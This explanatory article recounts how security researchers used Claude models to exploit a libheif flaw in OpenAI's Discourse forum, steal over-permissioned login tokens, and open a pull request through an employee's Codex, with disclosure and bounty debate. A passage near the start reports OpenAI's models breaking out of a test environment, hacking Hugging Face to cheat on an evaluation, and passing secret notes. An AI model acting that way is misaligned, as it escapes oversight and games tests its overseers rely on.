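# The 2026 Hack of OpenAI and Fortune's Warning to Every Company

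## What Fortune reported and which hack it meant

On 25 July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron broke into the community forum of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. From there they got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and through one of those accounts they reached an internal code repository. They worked with Claude, a family of AI models from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. They told OpenAI the same day. *Hacking OpenAI*, the account they published on 13 September under their online handles (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), puts the time from first discovery to repository access at less than 72 hours.

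Nine days after that account appeared, *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline* (Kahn, 2026) carried a warning to readers of the business magazine Fortune. Jeremy Kahn, the magazine's AI editor, wrote the piece as an edition of its newsletter Eye on AI. The edition's description includes the words "Why the recent hack of OpenAI should worry every company". The web address uses nearly the same wording, but with "every CEO".

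Fortune's warning includes companies that build no AI and run no forum, so it can only be right if weaknesses like OpenAI's also exist well beyond OpenAI.

Kahn called the newsletter "a bit of a potpourri", and its headline item was about a separate subject, a possible US-China hotline for AI incidents that raise national security concerns. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had announced two days earlier that officials from the two countries would hold further talks about it. Kahn thought a hotline might keep an accident from growing into a war, and he cited a near miss. According to CNN, the US military had launched aircraft earlier in the year to intercept a Chinese ship because an AI-generated intelligence report had wrongly suggested that it was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Kahn was much less sure that a hotline would help against an AI system that escaped human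 control, hacked banks and copied itself onto servers around the world.

The passage is about rogue AI, but in the hack of OpenAI's forum, people picked the target and used AI as a tool. A reader who went straight from that passage to "the OpenAI hack" could easily picture the wrong event, because one that fits the passage much better had already happened in 2026.

### Other events that go by the same name

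In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), the models entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI claimed responsibility on 21 July. Hacktron broke into the forum four days later. OpenAI was therefore the source of one hack and the victim of another in the same month, and headlines did not always make the difference clear. For example, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) is about the attack that OpenAI's models carried out, but if its title is shortened to "OpenAI's hack", it could refer to either one.

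Three weeks earlier, on 1 September, Kahn had also written to companies in the same newsletter about a different attack, the one on Hugging Face. In *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) drew lessons from the post-mortems. In the headline, he urged "all companies" to rethink how they secure AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps by themselves. The two columns have the same author and audience, so anyone searching for Fortune's warning about an OpenAI hack can mistake this one for the later one.

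The 2026 hack is also confused with an earlier one. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, says the hacker took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed it. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Does Not Disclose AI Technology Chatroom Hacking Incident*, management told staff at a meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no customer information.

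The 2023 and 2026 hacks involved different OpenAI forums. The 2023 thief wanted what employees had written on a private forum. In 2026, Hacktron's researchers targeted a public forum because people log in to it with their OpenAI accounts, and they had little use for its contents.

Kahn's description line of 22 September very likely refers to the hack involving Hacktron, though neither the line nor the web address names Hacktron. The line describes a hack *of* OpenAI, whereas the late July to early September headlines in Fortune's index of hacking stories described OpenAI's models or agents as the hackers. In those headlines, they "went rogue and hacked Hugging Face" or breached a customer at a second tech company.

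The date also indicates that "recent" refers to the break-in Hacktron described. When Kahn's newsletter went out on 22 September, the Hugging Face attack was more than two months old and the theft from the internal forum more than three years old. Hacktron's account was nine days old, and the press was just picking it up. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* appeared on 18 September, as did *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026), a short summary for the security trade. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) followed on the morning of the 22nd, some hours before the newsletter.

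What a company should worry about depends on which hack Fortune meant. After the Hugging Face attack, Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Axios that security leaders should know whether they can spot an AI operating inside their network and shut it down fast. That is good advice for dealing with an AI intruder that acts by itself, but it is less relevant to three people who get in through a flaw in a supplier's software and then use an employee's login.

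### The four parties

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Codex, a coding agent that can read and change code in the repositories a user connects to it. Developers trade advice about OpenAI's products on the company's forum, community.openai.com. A thread there, *Complete and Ongoing History of the OpenAI Developer Community*, celebrates the forum's millionth member and reproduces a history by the site's AI bot, which traces the forum to a small group of people building on the GPT-3 model in 2021. Employees could also log in to the forum, which turned out to be the weak point.

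Hacktron describes itself as an AI security company and sells software that tests other people's code. Harsh Jaiswal led the work on OpenAI, alongside Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, as part of a larger project the team had started a few months earlier to look for vulnerabilities at the leading AI companies. Hacktron has an obvious interest in the story. Its account appears on its own website, next to a button for booking a demonstration, and invites firms that may have the same flaw to get in touch. That is a reason to look for confirmation from OpenAI and Discourse, but a weak reason to doubt that the break-in happened, since OpenAI fixed the problem and paid for the report.

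Discourse is both forum software and the company behind it. OpenAI's forum uses the software, and the company hosts the forum, so the first machine the researchers broke into belonged to a supplier. Many companies put their own name and login button on a site that somebody else runs, and visitors have no particular reason to notice.

The researchers used two versions of Anthropic's Claude, starting with Claude Opus 4.8 and then using Claude Opus 5, which came out while they were working. The rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI attracted headlines, some of them misleading. The researchers took over employees' accounts, but CBS News wrote of a hack of ChatGPT, which sounds as if they had tampered with the model itself. The coverage also tended to focus on Claude. Bradbury, writing for the security company Malwarebytes, took the episode as a sign of how quickly AI is making sophisticated hacking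 easier. How far it supports that reading depends on which parts of the work the models did and which parts required three experienced people.

### Security terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. The researchers relied on two. The first was a programming error in libheif, an open-source library that decodes photographs in the HEIC format, which iPhones use. The second was a configuration mistake in OpenAI's login system. A vulnerability can exist in a program for years without harming anyone until someone develops an *exploit*, a working method or program that takes advantage of it.

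An *exploit chain* is a series of vulnerabilities that attackers use in sequence, each giving the access that the next one needs. The libheif flaw alone would have given the researchers control of a discussion forum. They needed control of a service such as the forum to test their idea about the login system, and they could reach OpenAI's code only by combining the two.

The researchers gained *remote code execution* on the forum, which means they could run their own commands on its server over a network. An ordinary member can only ask a forum's server to do a fixed set of things, such as show a page or store a picture. With remote code execution, the same member can make the server do anything its software has permission to do, which may include reading other members' data or changing what happens when they log in. The researchers got this access by uploading an image file they had designed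 to cause an error in the program that decodes it.

*Single sign-on*, or SSO, lets a person log in to several services with one account, as with the "Sign in with Google" button on many websites. OpenAI's forum had a similar button, "Sign in with OpenAI", which sent visitors to OpenAI's own login service and back. With SSO, people need fewer passwords and the company has fewer login systems to secure. Control of the forum should not have given anyone access to anything else at OpenAI, but because of the configuration mistake, the researchers could use it to reach the accounts of people who logged in there.

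A ChatGPT account used to hold little more than a record of conversations, but *connectors* now let ChatGPT or Codex read or act in other services, such as email, the workplace chat program Slack, or GitHub, where many companies keep their code. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, remarked in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced a week after the break-in that many people at the company connect their ChatGPT to Slack, and that colleagues dislike it when somebody's ChatGPT messages them asking for help. An intruder in such an account can reach whatever its owner has connected. According to rootxharsh and colleagues, the range of what they could in theory have reached was "huge". They say they used the access only to open a harmless *pull request* (a proposed change that others review before it becomes part of the code) through an employee's Codex, which let them prove they had got in without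 having to read anything sensitive.

SmarterX, commenting on a separate incident with one of OpenAI's agents, says its policy is deliberately conservative about which AI models it allows to access company data through connectors.

A *bug bounty* is a programme in which a company pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities and sets limits on what they may test. People who find a flaw can then be paid for it legally instead of selling or exploiting it. Hacktron's team sent its report to OpenAI through such a programme on the day of the break-in, and OpenAI paid $6,500 on 1 September. In a comment on the award, OpenAI said that the programme's rules had explicitly excluded testing against the forum and that the payment was only for the flaw on OpenAI's side.

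## How the researchers got in

rootxharsh and colleagues set out the break-in as a chain of nine links: libheif, the Debian operating system, the image converter ImageMagick, Discourse, the OpenAI forum, OpenAI's single sign-on, ChatGPT and Codex, GitHub, and finally OpenAI's internal repositories. Most of these links worked as their makers intended. ImageMagick converts pictures, forums accept photographs, and Codex proposes changes to code. The trouble came from the decoding error in libheif, which Debian had not yet corrected, and from the configuration mistake in the sign-on system.

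The dates and times below are in UTC.

| When | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Reviewed how Discourse handles uploaded pictures and found that its copy of libheif lacked a fix |
| 24 July | Built an exploit that worked only with a standard memory protection switched off |
| Evening of 24 July to morning of 25 July | Got the exploit working with the protection on, then tried it on a forum of their own |
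| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | Ran commands on the server of OpenAI's forum |
| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | Reported the problem to OpenAI |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | Entered an employee's account and opened a pull request in OpenAI's code |
| 25 July, about 15:30 | Stopped testing |

Even if the team started at midnight on the 23rd, it finished within 64 hours, so its claim of less than 72 hours is correct. Some press coverage gives other dates. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) wrongly dates the events to June.

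### Why they chose the forum

The researchers first became interested in OpenAI's login system, and only later in its forum. After studying the company's services, they suspected that anyone who controlled a site with the "Sign in with OpenAI" button could get from there into other OpenAI products. They needed control of such a site to test this.

A public forum is a natural target because it has to let strangers register and upload files. Discourse itself was not an easy target. The team had looked into it before, and this time decided to attack one of its dependencies instead. Even if Discourse's developers review their own code carefully, a forum also inherits flaws from the large amount of other people's software it relies on.

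### How a photograph could run commands

On 23 July the team began to trace what happens to a picture after a member uploads it. Discourse normally checks pictures with FastImage, a small tool that reads just enough of a file to learn its type and dimensions. FastImage could not read HEIF, the family of formats that includes the iPhone's HEIC, so Discourse passed HEIF files to ImageMagick, a much bigger program that converts pictures between formats. ImageMagick used libheif to decode them.

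Decoding a picture is riskier than measuring it. A program can find a picture's width by reading a few numbers, but to decode the picture it has to unpack the whole file, following a description of how the parts fit together that was written by whoever made the file. Anyone who could post a photograph on the forum could therefore feed a file of their own design directly into libheif.

The flaw they found there was a *heap buffer overflow*. A running program takes blocks of memory from a pool called the heap, and a block that holds data is called a buffer. Before decoding a picture, the program calculates how big a buffer it needs. If the result is too small and nothing catches the error, the program writes past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever is next to it in memory.

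An accidentally damaged photograph usually crashes the program. An attacker, however, can choose what the excess data in the image contains. If that data replaces something that determines what the program does next, the program may stop following its own instructions and run the attacker's commands on the forum's server.

### The fix that had not reached the forum

The researchers exploited an old error in libheif. Its developers had changed the faulty code the year before but had not documented the change as a security fix. That omission mattered because of how software gets from the people who write it to the people who run it.

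Discourse distributes its forum as a Docker image, a ready-made package that includes an operating system and everything else the forum needs. The image used Debian, a version of Linux. Debian's maintainers mostly keep each program at one version for the life of a release, so that nothing changes unexpectedly, and copy in security fixes from newer versions. This works well if they can tell which changes are security fixes, but they have much less reason to copy a change that looks like routine tidying.

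Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, checked Hacktron's account against the official security notices and supplies the missing dates. The flaw's entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, CVE-2026-32882, appeared on 19 May 2026. Version 1.22.0 of libheif contains the fix. At the time of the break-in, Debian 12 still came with version 1.19.7 and Debian 13 with 1.19.8, both vulnerable. Debian did not release a corrected package until 8 August.

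The break-in came 67 days after the flaw appeared in the catalogue and two weeks before Debian fixed it. During those weeks, anyone could have looked up the flaw, compared version numbers and concluded that Debian systems were exposed. In *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, Trent (2026) therefore calls the episode a "patch-level problem" in a decoder underneath a community site and objects to treating it as the discovery of an exotic new weakness.

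It is harder to say who was responsible for fixing the flaw. Deutscher correctly writes that Discourse did not implement the patch, but this makes the job sound simpler than it was. Discourse's developers had not added libheif themselves; it came with ImageMagick and Debian. Cornelißen points out that it appears in none of Discourse's lockfiles, the files that list the exact libraries a program uses, so a scan of them would not have found the problem.

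Trent spreads the blame more widely: Debian packaged the decoder, Discourse inherited it, OpenAI attached its employees' logins to the forum, and nobody treated the decoder as a security boundary. This seems fair, though the same is true of much ordinary software, and the forum could end up with an old copy of libheif without anyone doing anything unusual.

On the standard severity scale, the catalogue entry for libheif has a score of 7.1 out of 10, while Discourse gave the problem in its own software an 8.8. A likely reason for the difference is that an error in a library may be hard for an attacker to reach, whereas a forum lets strangers upload the files that trigger it.

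### From a known flaw to control of the forum

On 24 July the team had an exploit, written with Claude Opus 4.8, that worked only when they turned off address space layout randomisation (ASLR). ASLR is a standard protection that places the parts of a program at different positions in memory each time it starts, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know which address to target. Discourse runs with ASLR on, so the exploit was useless against a real forum.

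Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening. Within about three hours, the model had produced an exploit that worked on a Mac. It then adapted the exploit to Discourse's servers, which used a different type of processor and memory management. By the morning of 25 July, the researchers could run commands on a copy of Discourse on their own equipment by uploading a picture to it.

Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, reports that before attacking OpenAI's forum, the researchers rehearsed on one of their own, which they had set up on Discourse's commercial hosting service. Claude took four hours to get in. According to Cornelißen, they proved it by reading a minor system file from the server. This was a much better test than a laptop because Discourse also hosts OpenAI's forum, so a picture that worked on one would probably work on the other. Any failed attempts would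 affect only the researchers' own forum.

Between 05:00 and 06:00 on 25 July, they ran their own commands on the server behind community.openai.com and gained administrative access to the forum.

There is little reason to doubt this part, because Discourse published a security advisory about the flaw three days later and told people who run their own forums to rebuild them. At this point, the researchers controlled only a discussion board.

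### From the forum to ChatGPT accounts

OpenAI's forum used a common login standard called OpenID Connect, or OIDC. A regular user who had logged out and could not get back in posted a complaint on Discourse's support site titled *OIDC Error for OpenAI Discourse forum*.

With OpenID Connect, a visitor types their password on OpenAI's login page, so the forum never handles it. The login service then sends the visitor's browser back to the forum with a code that works only once, and the forum's server exchanges the code for *tokens*, which are strings of characters that work like passes. One token identifies the person who logged in. The forum may also receive an access token, which lets it make requests to OpenAI on that person's behalf, within limits OpenAI sets.

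A forum only needs this exchange to confirm that a visitor is the same person who registered earlier, and perhaps to provide a name and email address. A token for that purpose should not work anywhere else. If someone breaks into the forum and copies every token on the server, they should get some names and email addresses but no access to anyone's ChatGPT account.

OpenAI's tokens permitted far more than that. OffSeq's *AI-Built Exploit and Sign-In Flaw Opened Path to Internal OpenAI Code* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a report in the trade publication SecurityWeek, says they carried excessive permissions for OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs use the company's services. The summary would be weak evidence by itself, but a separate news report supports it. *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, says the researchers obtained users'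 login tokens from the forum's server and that some of those tokens worked outside the forum. OpenAI's fix is also consistent with this, since the company reduced the permissions of the forum's tokens and cancelled the affected ones.

The arrangement was a bit like a hotel giving its car-park attendant a copy of every guest's room key, when the attendant only needs to know which car belongs to which guest. An honest attendant never tries the keys, so the mistake can go unnoticed for years, but it becomes serious if somebody steals them from the attendant.

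Control of the forum gave the researchers control of ChatGPT and Codex accounts because they controlled the machine that received the tokens, and a token generally works for whoever presents it. They did not have to guess a password or trick anyone into typing one. Plumb reports that the takeover required nothing further from people who had logged in to the forum, so there was no suspicious link for them to avoid. A stronger password would not have protected them either, because the researchers came in after the login had succeeded.

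The researchers say they picked the forum because they expected its login to lead to other services. Finding that some tokens worked elsewhere therefore confirmed their suspicion, although 第一财经 writes that it surprised them. They may well have been surprised by how much the tokens allowed.

The researchers say they took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, although most of the coverage mentions only the one they used to reach the code. They also say that any user or employee who logged in to the forum could have lost control of their ChatGPT and Codex account. That is plausible given how the flaw worked, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to issue narrower login tokens to ordinary members than to staff.

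It still describes only what was possible, and how many members were exposed is hard to estimate. The forum has more than a million members, but tokens usually expire, and many people who once asked a question there probably haven't returned. An intruder who stayed on the server unnoticed could have collected new tokens as people logged in, but the researchers were there only for hours and were mainly targeting an employee.

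They also say that they could have got in without the forum. Trent and Cornelißen both report that Hacktron attributes the step from forum to account solely to a flaw in OpenAI's sign-on, so breaking into any other service with the same login would have had the same result. They are known to have shown this only on the forum, and it would not have worked on a site whose login OpenAI had configured more strictly. The claim does explain why fixing libheif would not have been enough. The fix would have closed one way of reaching the tokens but left them as powerful as before.

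Deutscher goes further and writes that the same sign-on system also manages employees' access to sensitive internal systems. The researchers got into ChatGPT and Codex accounts, and reached the company's code through a link that an employee had already set up. They did not show that they could log in to everything an employee could.

### The pull request

The researchers sent OpenAI their first report before they accessed its code. They say they submitted it between 08:00 and 10:00. OpenAI confirmed its fix at 22:49, roughly 14 hours later, which puts the report a little before 09:00, about three hours after the forum was compromised. The researchers say they had already confirmed by then that the problem extended beyond the forum to other OpenAI products.

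The researchers took their most intrusive step after they had told the company about the flaw. Between 13:30 and 15:30, they went further in, using an employee's account to show what the flaw could lead to in practice. Their report that they could take over accounts was already serious, but a pull request in the company's own code made it much harder to dismiss.

This employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's GitHub organisation. 李's *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了* reports that the researchers then told Codex to open a pull request, and it did. They did not need the employee's GitHub password because the employee had already given Codex permission to work there. On GitHub, the request would have looked much like any other task an employee had given a coding agent.

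The pull request, number 1186742, changed only a README (a text file that explains what a project is), according to Trent. GitHub numbers a repository's pull requests and discussion threads in a single sequence, so a number above one million suggests that the researchers had reached a very busy repository.

They had in fact reached OpenAI's *monorepo*, a single repository that holds the code of many projects. Sources quoted by the Wall Street Journal, whose report Deutscher cites, said it contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". According to 第一财经, it does not hold the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The code would reveal a lot about how OpenAI builds its systems, but a thief would need the weights to run a copy of ChatGPT's models.

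The pull request proves that the researchers could submit a change under an employee's name, but not that they could have made the change part of OpenAI's software. They did not try to plant malicious code, which would still have had to get past any review that OpenAI required, perhaps hidden in something that looked useful.

A review before merging does not stop anyone from reading code. Plumb explains that GitHub grants access to a whole repository and cannot hide some of its folders from a person or agent with access. One employee's account might open only a few repositories at a company that has many small ones, but in a monorepo the same account can expose nearly everything.

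Accounts differ on how much the researchers read. Plumb writes that they stopped short of reading OpenAI's source code. 第一财经 says they could read some of the files. CBS News says they retrieved key data on where the company stored and managed its code. According to OffSeq, OpenAI's review found limited reading of private repository metadata (information about the code, such as file names and dates) and commits (records of individual changes).

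Much of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish being able to read the code from actually reading it. An account that can propose a change to a file can usually read that file and others around it. Codex also has to look up some information about a repository before it can open a pull request there. The researchers could therefore have left traces of limited reading in OpenAI's records without studying its code. The evidence suggests that they accessed a small amount, mostly as a by-product of the pull request, and could have accessed much more.

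There is less evidence about the other services that employees might have connected. 李 lists Outlook, Gmail and Google Drive among the services people may link to ChatGPT or Codex. Brockman's remark about his colleagues makes Slack a realistic possibility, but OffSeq reports no confirmed access to Slack messages.

After opening the pull request, the researchers added it to their report and messaged friends at OpenAI on X, in case nobody was watching the bug bounty inbox on a Saturday. They stopped all testing at about 15:30.

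## What OpenAI and Discourse confirmed and disputed

OpenAI told the researchers at 22:49 UTC on 25 July, a little over seven hours after they stopped testing, that it had fixed the problem. Discourse had its own fix two days later. Neither company seems to dispute that the break-in happened, but OpenAI objects that its bug bounty rules did not allow attacks on the forum.

### The reports and the repairs

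The researchers reported to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, and to Discourse through Bugcrowd's competitor HackerOne. The dates below come from rootxharsh and colleagues, except Debian's, which Cornelißen found in the official notices.

| When (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 UTC | The researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI |
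| 25 July, by about 15:30 UTC | They added the pull request to their report |
| 25 July, 22:49 UTC | OpenAI confirmed its fix |
| 25 July | The researchers reported the forum flaw to Discourse |
| 26 July | Discourse replied |
| 27 July | Discourse had a fix ready |
| 28 July | Discourse published a security advisory |
| 8 August | Debian released a corrected libheif package |
| 1 September | OpenAI paid $6,500 and marked the report as resolved |
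| 13 September | Hacktron published its account |

Fourteen hours from report to fix is fast, particularly on a Saturday. However, the login flaw was still open more than four hours after the first report, when the researchers used it to enter an employee's account. OpenAI confirmed its fix about seven hours after the researchers added the pull request to the report. Either the first report or this addition could have prompted the fix.

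OpenAI's fix mattered more to OpenAI than Discourse's did, because once the forum's tokens no longer opened ChatGPT accounts, an intruder on the forum's server could do much less damage. The picture flaw still put every other Discourse forum at risk, and Discourse had its fix ready 12 days before Debian released a corrected package. Discourse also added *sandboxing*, which runs the program that processes pictures with little access to the rest of the server. This should also limit the damage from future decoding errors in any library.

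Discourse's advisory, GHSA-vhm9-85gw-x335, is the best outside evidence for the first half of the break-in. It covers older Docker images of the forum software, which may contain a version of libheif that lets an attacker run commands by uploading a picture. Discourse patched the forums it hosts, but people who run their own have to rebuild them. According to rootxharsh and colleagues, updating through the forum's web interface may not be enough, because it may not update the underlying Docker image, which contains libheif. An administrator could therefore see a current version of Discourse and still have the old version of libheif.

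The researchers call both of their vulnerabilities "critical", which on the standard severity scale means a score of 9.0 or above. The official scores for Discourse and libheif are both in the "high" band, one level lower. OpenAI's configuration mistake has no comparable score, which is normal because the public catalogue mostly covers software distributed for others to install. Discourse's score of 8.8 is still high enough to justify rebuilding a forum the same day.

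The developers of sharp, another image-processing program, have also warned users about libheif. Their advisory, which Docker Scout's *GHSA-rgj7-g3m4-5g8c* reproduces, covers several flaws in the library, two of them rated critical, that could let an attacker run commands on common Linux systems under certain conditions. The flaw the researchers used on the forum may not be among them, but the warning makes it more plausible that an attacker could take over a server with a malformed photograph.

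### What OpenAI paid for

When OpenAI paid the $6,500, it made a point of not rewarding what it called "the actions against Discourse".

The researchers received $6,500 for a flaw that had led them into OpenAI's main code repository. That was 6.5% of the company's maximum reward, which it had raised from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). OpenAI may have judged only the configuration mistake, not what the researchers reached through the forum. That would fit its comment, but it would understate how serious the flaw was, because the danger of an over-powerful token depends on what a thief can access with it.

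Some news reports left out the restriction. *Investigadores afirman haber hackeado OpenAI con la IA Claude de Anthropic* (ABC Color, 2026), an AFP story, describes the break-in as an authorised exercise. *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026) says the researchers attacked OpenAI as part of its bug bounty programme. The mistake is understandable, because the team reported through the programme and OpenAI paid. But OpenAI had not authorised the attack on the forum, and OpenAI says the rules stated this explicitly.

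### Whether the researchers had permission

Running commands on someone else's computer without permission is a crime in most countries, and a bug bounty gives that permission only within its rules. On its security page, OpenAI welcomes good-faith hackers and encourages responsible research, and refers them to the programme's rules for details. Acting in good faith may affect how a company treats someone who breaks those rules, but it doesn't change which systems the rules cover.

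OpenAI probably excluded the forum because Discourse hosts it, and a customer can't normally invite strangers to break into its supplier's computers. Permission would have had to come from Discourse, which does take reports through HackerOne. Discourse accepted this report and acted on it quickly, but that doesn't mean it had agreed to the attack.

The researchers had already proved on their own forum that Discourse had a flaw. They could have reported that and stopped, but Discourse's fix would have left OpenAI's mistake in place.

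An outsider without control of a site's server can't easily see what OpenAI's tokens permit, but the researchers could have taken the cautious route of telling OpenAI what they suspected and asking permission to test it. OpenAI might have found the mistake within a day, or it might have set the message aside, since bug bounty programmes get many reports of unconfirmed flaws. OpenAI paid for a finding that the researchers had confirmed by going outside its rules, and its comment reads like an attempt to reward the finding without encouraging people to break the rules.

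### Whether they needed an employee's account

The researchers could have proved the flaw without entering employees' accounts. With control of the forum's server, they could have logged in to the forum as ordinary members, collected their own tokens and tried them on their own ChatGPT accounts. This would have exposed nobody else, and bounty programmes commonly ask testers to work this way.

The best argument for the extra step is that a test account could not have shown that an employee's login led to OpenAI's code, and that a stranger's pull request was bound to get attention on a weekend. The demonstration also revealed a danger in how employees had connected Codex to GitHub. OpenAI could have missed that danger if it had only fixed the tokens.

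However, the employee had not agreed to this, and a ChatGPT account can hold private conversations as well as work. The researchers say they compromised several accounts, though one was enough for the demonstration. They also created work for OpenAI, which could not simply take their word for what they had read, since a thief would make the same claim.

The researchers did show some restraint. They chose a harmless pull request and later removed the link to it from their published account at OpenAI's request. They also waited 50 days after the break-in to publish, by which time Debian's corrected package had been out for five weeks.

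According to OffSeq's summary, OpenAI's own review broadly supports their account, although it found "limited" reading rather than none. They seem to have caused little harm, but they went further than they needed to in order to prove the login flaw.

Сизов wrongly says that the researchers took over the employee's account before telling OpenAI about the flaw, which would make the takeover part of finding it. By their own timeline, they had reported the flaw hours earlier. This makes the intrusion look less secretive, because OpenAI had been told about the flaw, but also less necessary.

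### What the companies said and did afterwards

The Wall Street Journal reported the break-in on the evening of 17 September, and most other coverage followed. OpenAI said it had fixed the issues Hacktron found, according to Сизов, who cites the American press. CBS News reported on 18 September that the company had responded promptly. By 22 September, CBS News was presenting the work of three researchers in India as a sign of how vulnerable the leading AI companies are (*3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026).

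Сизов includes no comment from Anthropic. The company had nothing to repair, because the researchers used its models but did not break into its systems.

Outside experts disagreed about how much to blame OpenAI. Matt Fredrikson, the head of the AI security company Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that he did not think OpenAI had been neglecting its security lately, and that if this could happen there, it could happen to anyone. Trent blames OpenAI's operational security in the title of his article. The two may disagree less than it seems, because Fredrikson's defence applies well to the old decoder, which OpenAI inherited from a supplier, but less well to the tokens, which were OpenAI's own mistake. Fredrikson also sells AI security, so a warning that covers every company is good for his business.

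OpenAI's disapproval of the forum attack did not stop it from working with the attackers. On 6 November it announced a partnership with Hacktron to test whether its systems are secure when they interact with outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). The tests cover a problem very close to what went wrong in July. Hacktron would be an odd choice of partner if OpenAI thought the researchers had invented their results or behaved maliciously.

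The partnership was one of several changes that week. On 2 November, OpenAI announced a security "sprint" in which researchers from Cathedral, a firm that had a similar dispute with Anthropic, would work with OpenAI's staff and use its models to look for weaknesses. OpenAI also said it was improving its bug bounty. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the next day that the new top reward was for exceptional critical findings. OpenAI may have planned some of this before it heard from Hacktron. Still, when outsiders work with a company's own teams, they can agree with the company beforehand on what they may attack, instead of settling it five weeks later in a comment on a payment.

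### How much of Hacktron's account has outside support

Hacktron treated the publication partly as a marketing event. CBS News' report of 18 September links to Hacktron's account with a URL that contains tracking labels, which companies use to see which promotion brought a visitor to their site. The labels name the campaign "disclosure" and the item "openai-launch". Hacktron's interest in publicity is more likely to have affected its adjectives and its estimates of what might have happened than its description of the main events.

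Discourse and OpenAI both corroborate the core of Hacktron's account. Discourse's advisory confirms the picture flaw, and OpenAI's fix and payment confirm the flaw in its login system. OpenAI's review of what the researchers read also supports their claim that they reached the repository, though OffSeq's summary of that review is second-hand.

Hacktron's broader claims about ordinary members' accounts and about email and Slack have less support, because the public evidence covers only employees' accounts and one connected service. The "less than 72 hours" figure also depends partly on the researchers' own records, since the companies can confirm when they received the reports but not when the team started looking.

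The number of articles about the hack adds little to this, because some draw on the same source. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes CBS News and Hacktron, and CBS News' report of 18 September also quotes Hacktron. OpenAI and Hacktron have been partners since November, which gives both a reason to avoid reopening the argument in public.

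### What is still not public

Nobody seems to have said publicly whether anyone else used the flaws first. The libheif flaw had been public for weeks, and the mistake in the login system may be older. The best place to look would be OpenAI's records of how people used the forum's tokens, because a forum token in a request to Codex would be suspicious however the sender had obtained it. OpenAI may well have checked this already. Publishing the result, and how far back its records go, would be more useful than the assurance that it has fixed the issues.

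The number of exposed accounts is also unknown outside OpenAI. The company probably has a good estimate, because it cancelled the affected tokens and so must have been able to identify them.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI noticed the intrusion before the researchers reported it. At least seven hours passed between their first commands on the forum's server and their entry into an employee's account. If an alarm went off at OpenAI during those hours, nobody shut them out in time. Discourse was better placed to notice the first stage because it hosts the server, while OpenAI could have seen the tokens in use. The researchers say they stopped of their own accord. A malicious intruder would have had at least seven more hours before OpenAI confirmed its fix.

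## How much of the work Claude did

Claude found that the forum's copy of libheif lacked a fix, and it wrote the exploit. The three researchers chose the target, suspected that the forum's login would give access beyond the forum, found the flaw that confirmed this, and decided when to stop.

### Who did what

The table follows the account by rootxharsh and colleagues and the articles that draw on it.

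| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing OpenAI, then its forum | The researchers |
| Suspecting that the forum's login led to other services | The researchers |
| Tracing how the forum handles iPhone pictures | The researchers |
| Noticing the missing fix in libheif | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Writing an exploit that worked with ASLR off | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Writing one that worked with ASLR on | Claude Opus 5 |
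| Rehearsing on Hacktron's own forum | Claude Opus 5, on a task the researchers set up |
| Breaking into OpenAI's forum | The researchers, with the script from the rehearsal |
| Finding the flaw in OpenAI's login system | The researchers |
| Opening the pull request | OpenAI's Codex, on the researchers' instructions |
| Reporting the flaws and stopping | The researchers |

The researchers had narrowed the problem considerably before they involved Claude. They gave Opus 4.8 the Docker image that Discourse distributes and asked it to inspect one package, libheif, for security problems, which is a much smaller job than finding a way into OpenAI. The model was also checking for a flaw that was already public, though it still saved somebody a tedious search through old code changes.

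Claude's largest contribution was to the exploit. Few people can turn a memory error into control of a server, and Trent writes, without giving measurements, that it used to take an expert weeks. Trent credits the researchers with adapting the exploit from a Mac to Discourse's servers, while Cornelißen credits the model. Both accounts could be true if the researchers told Opus 5 what to change and it wrote the code.

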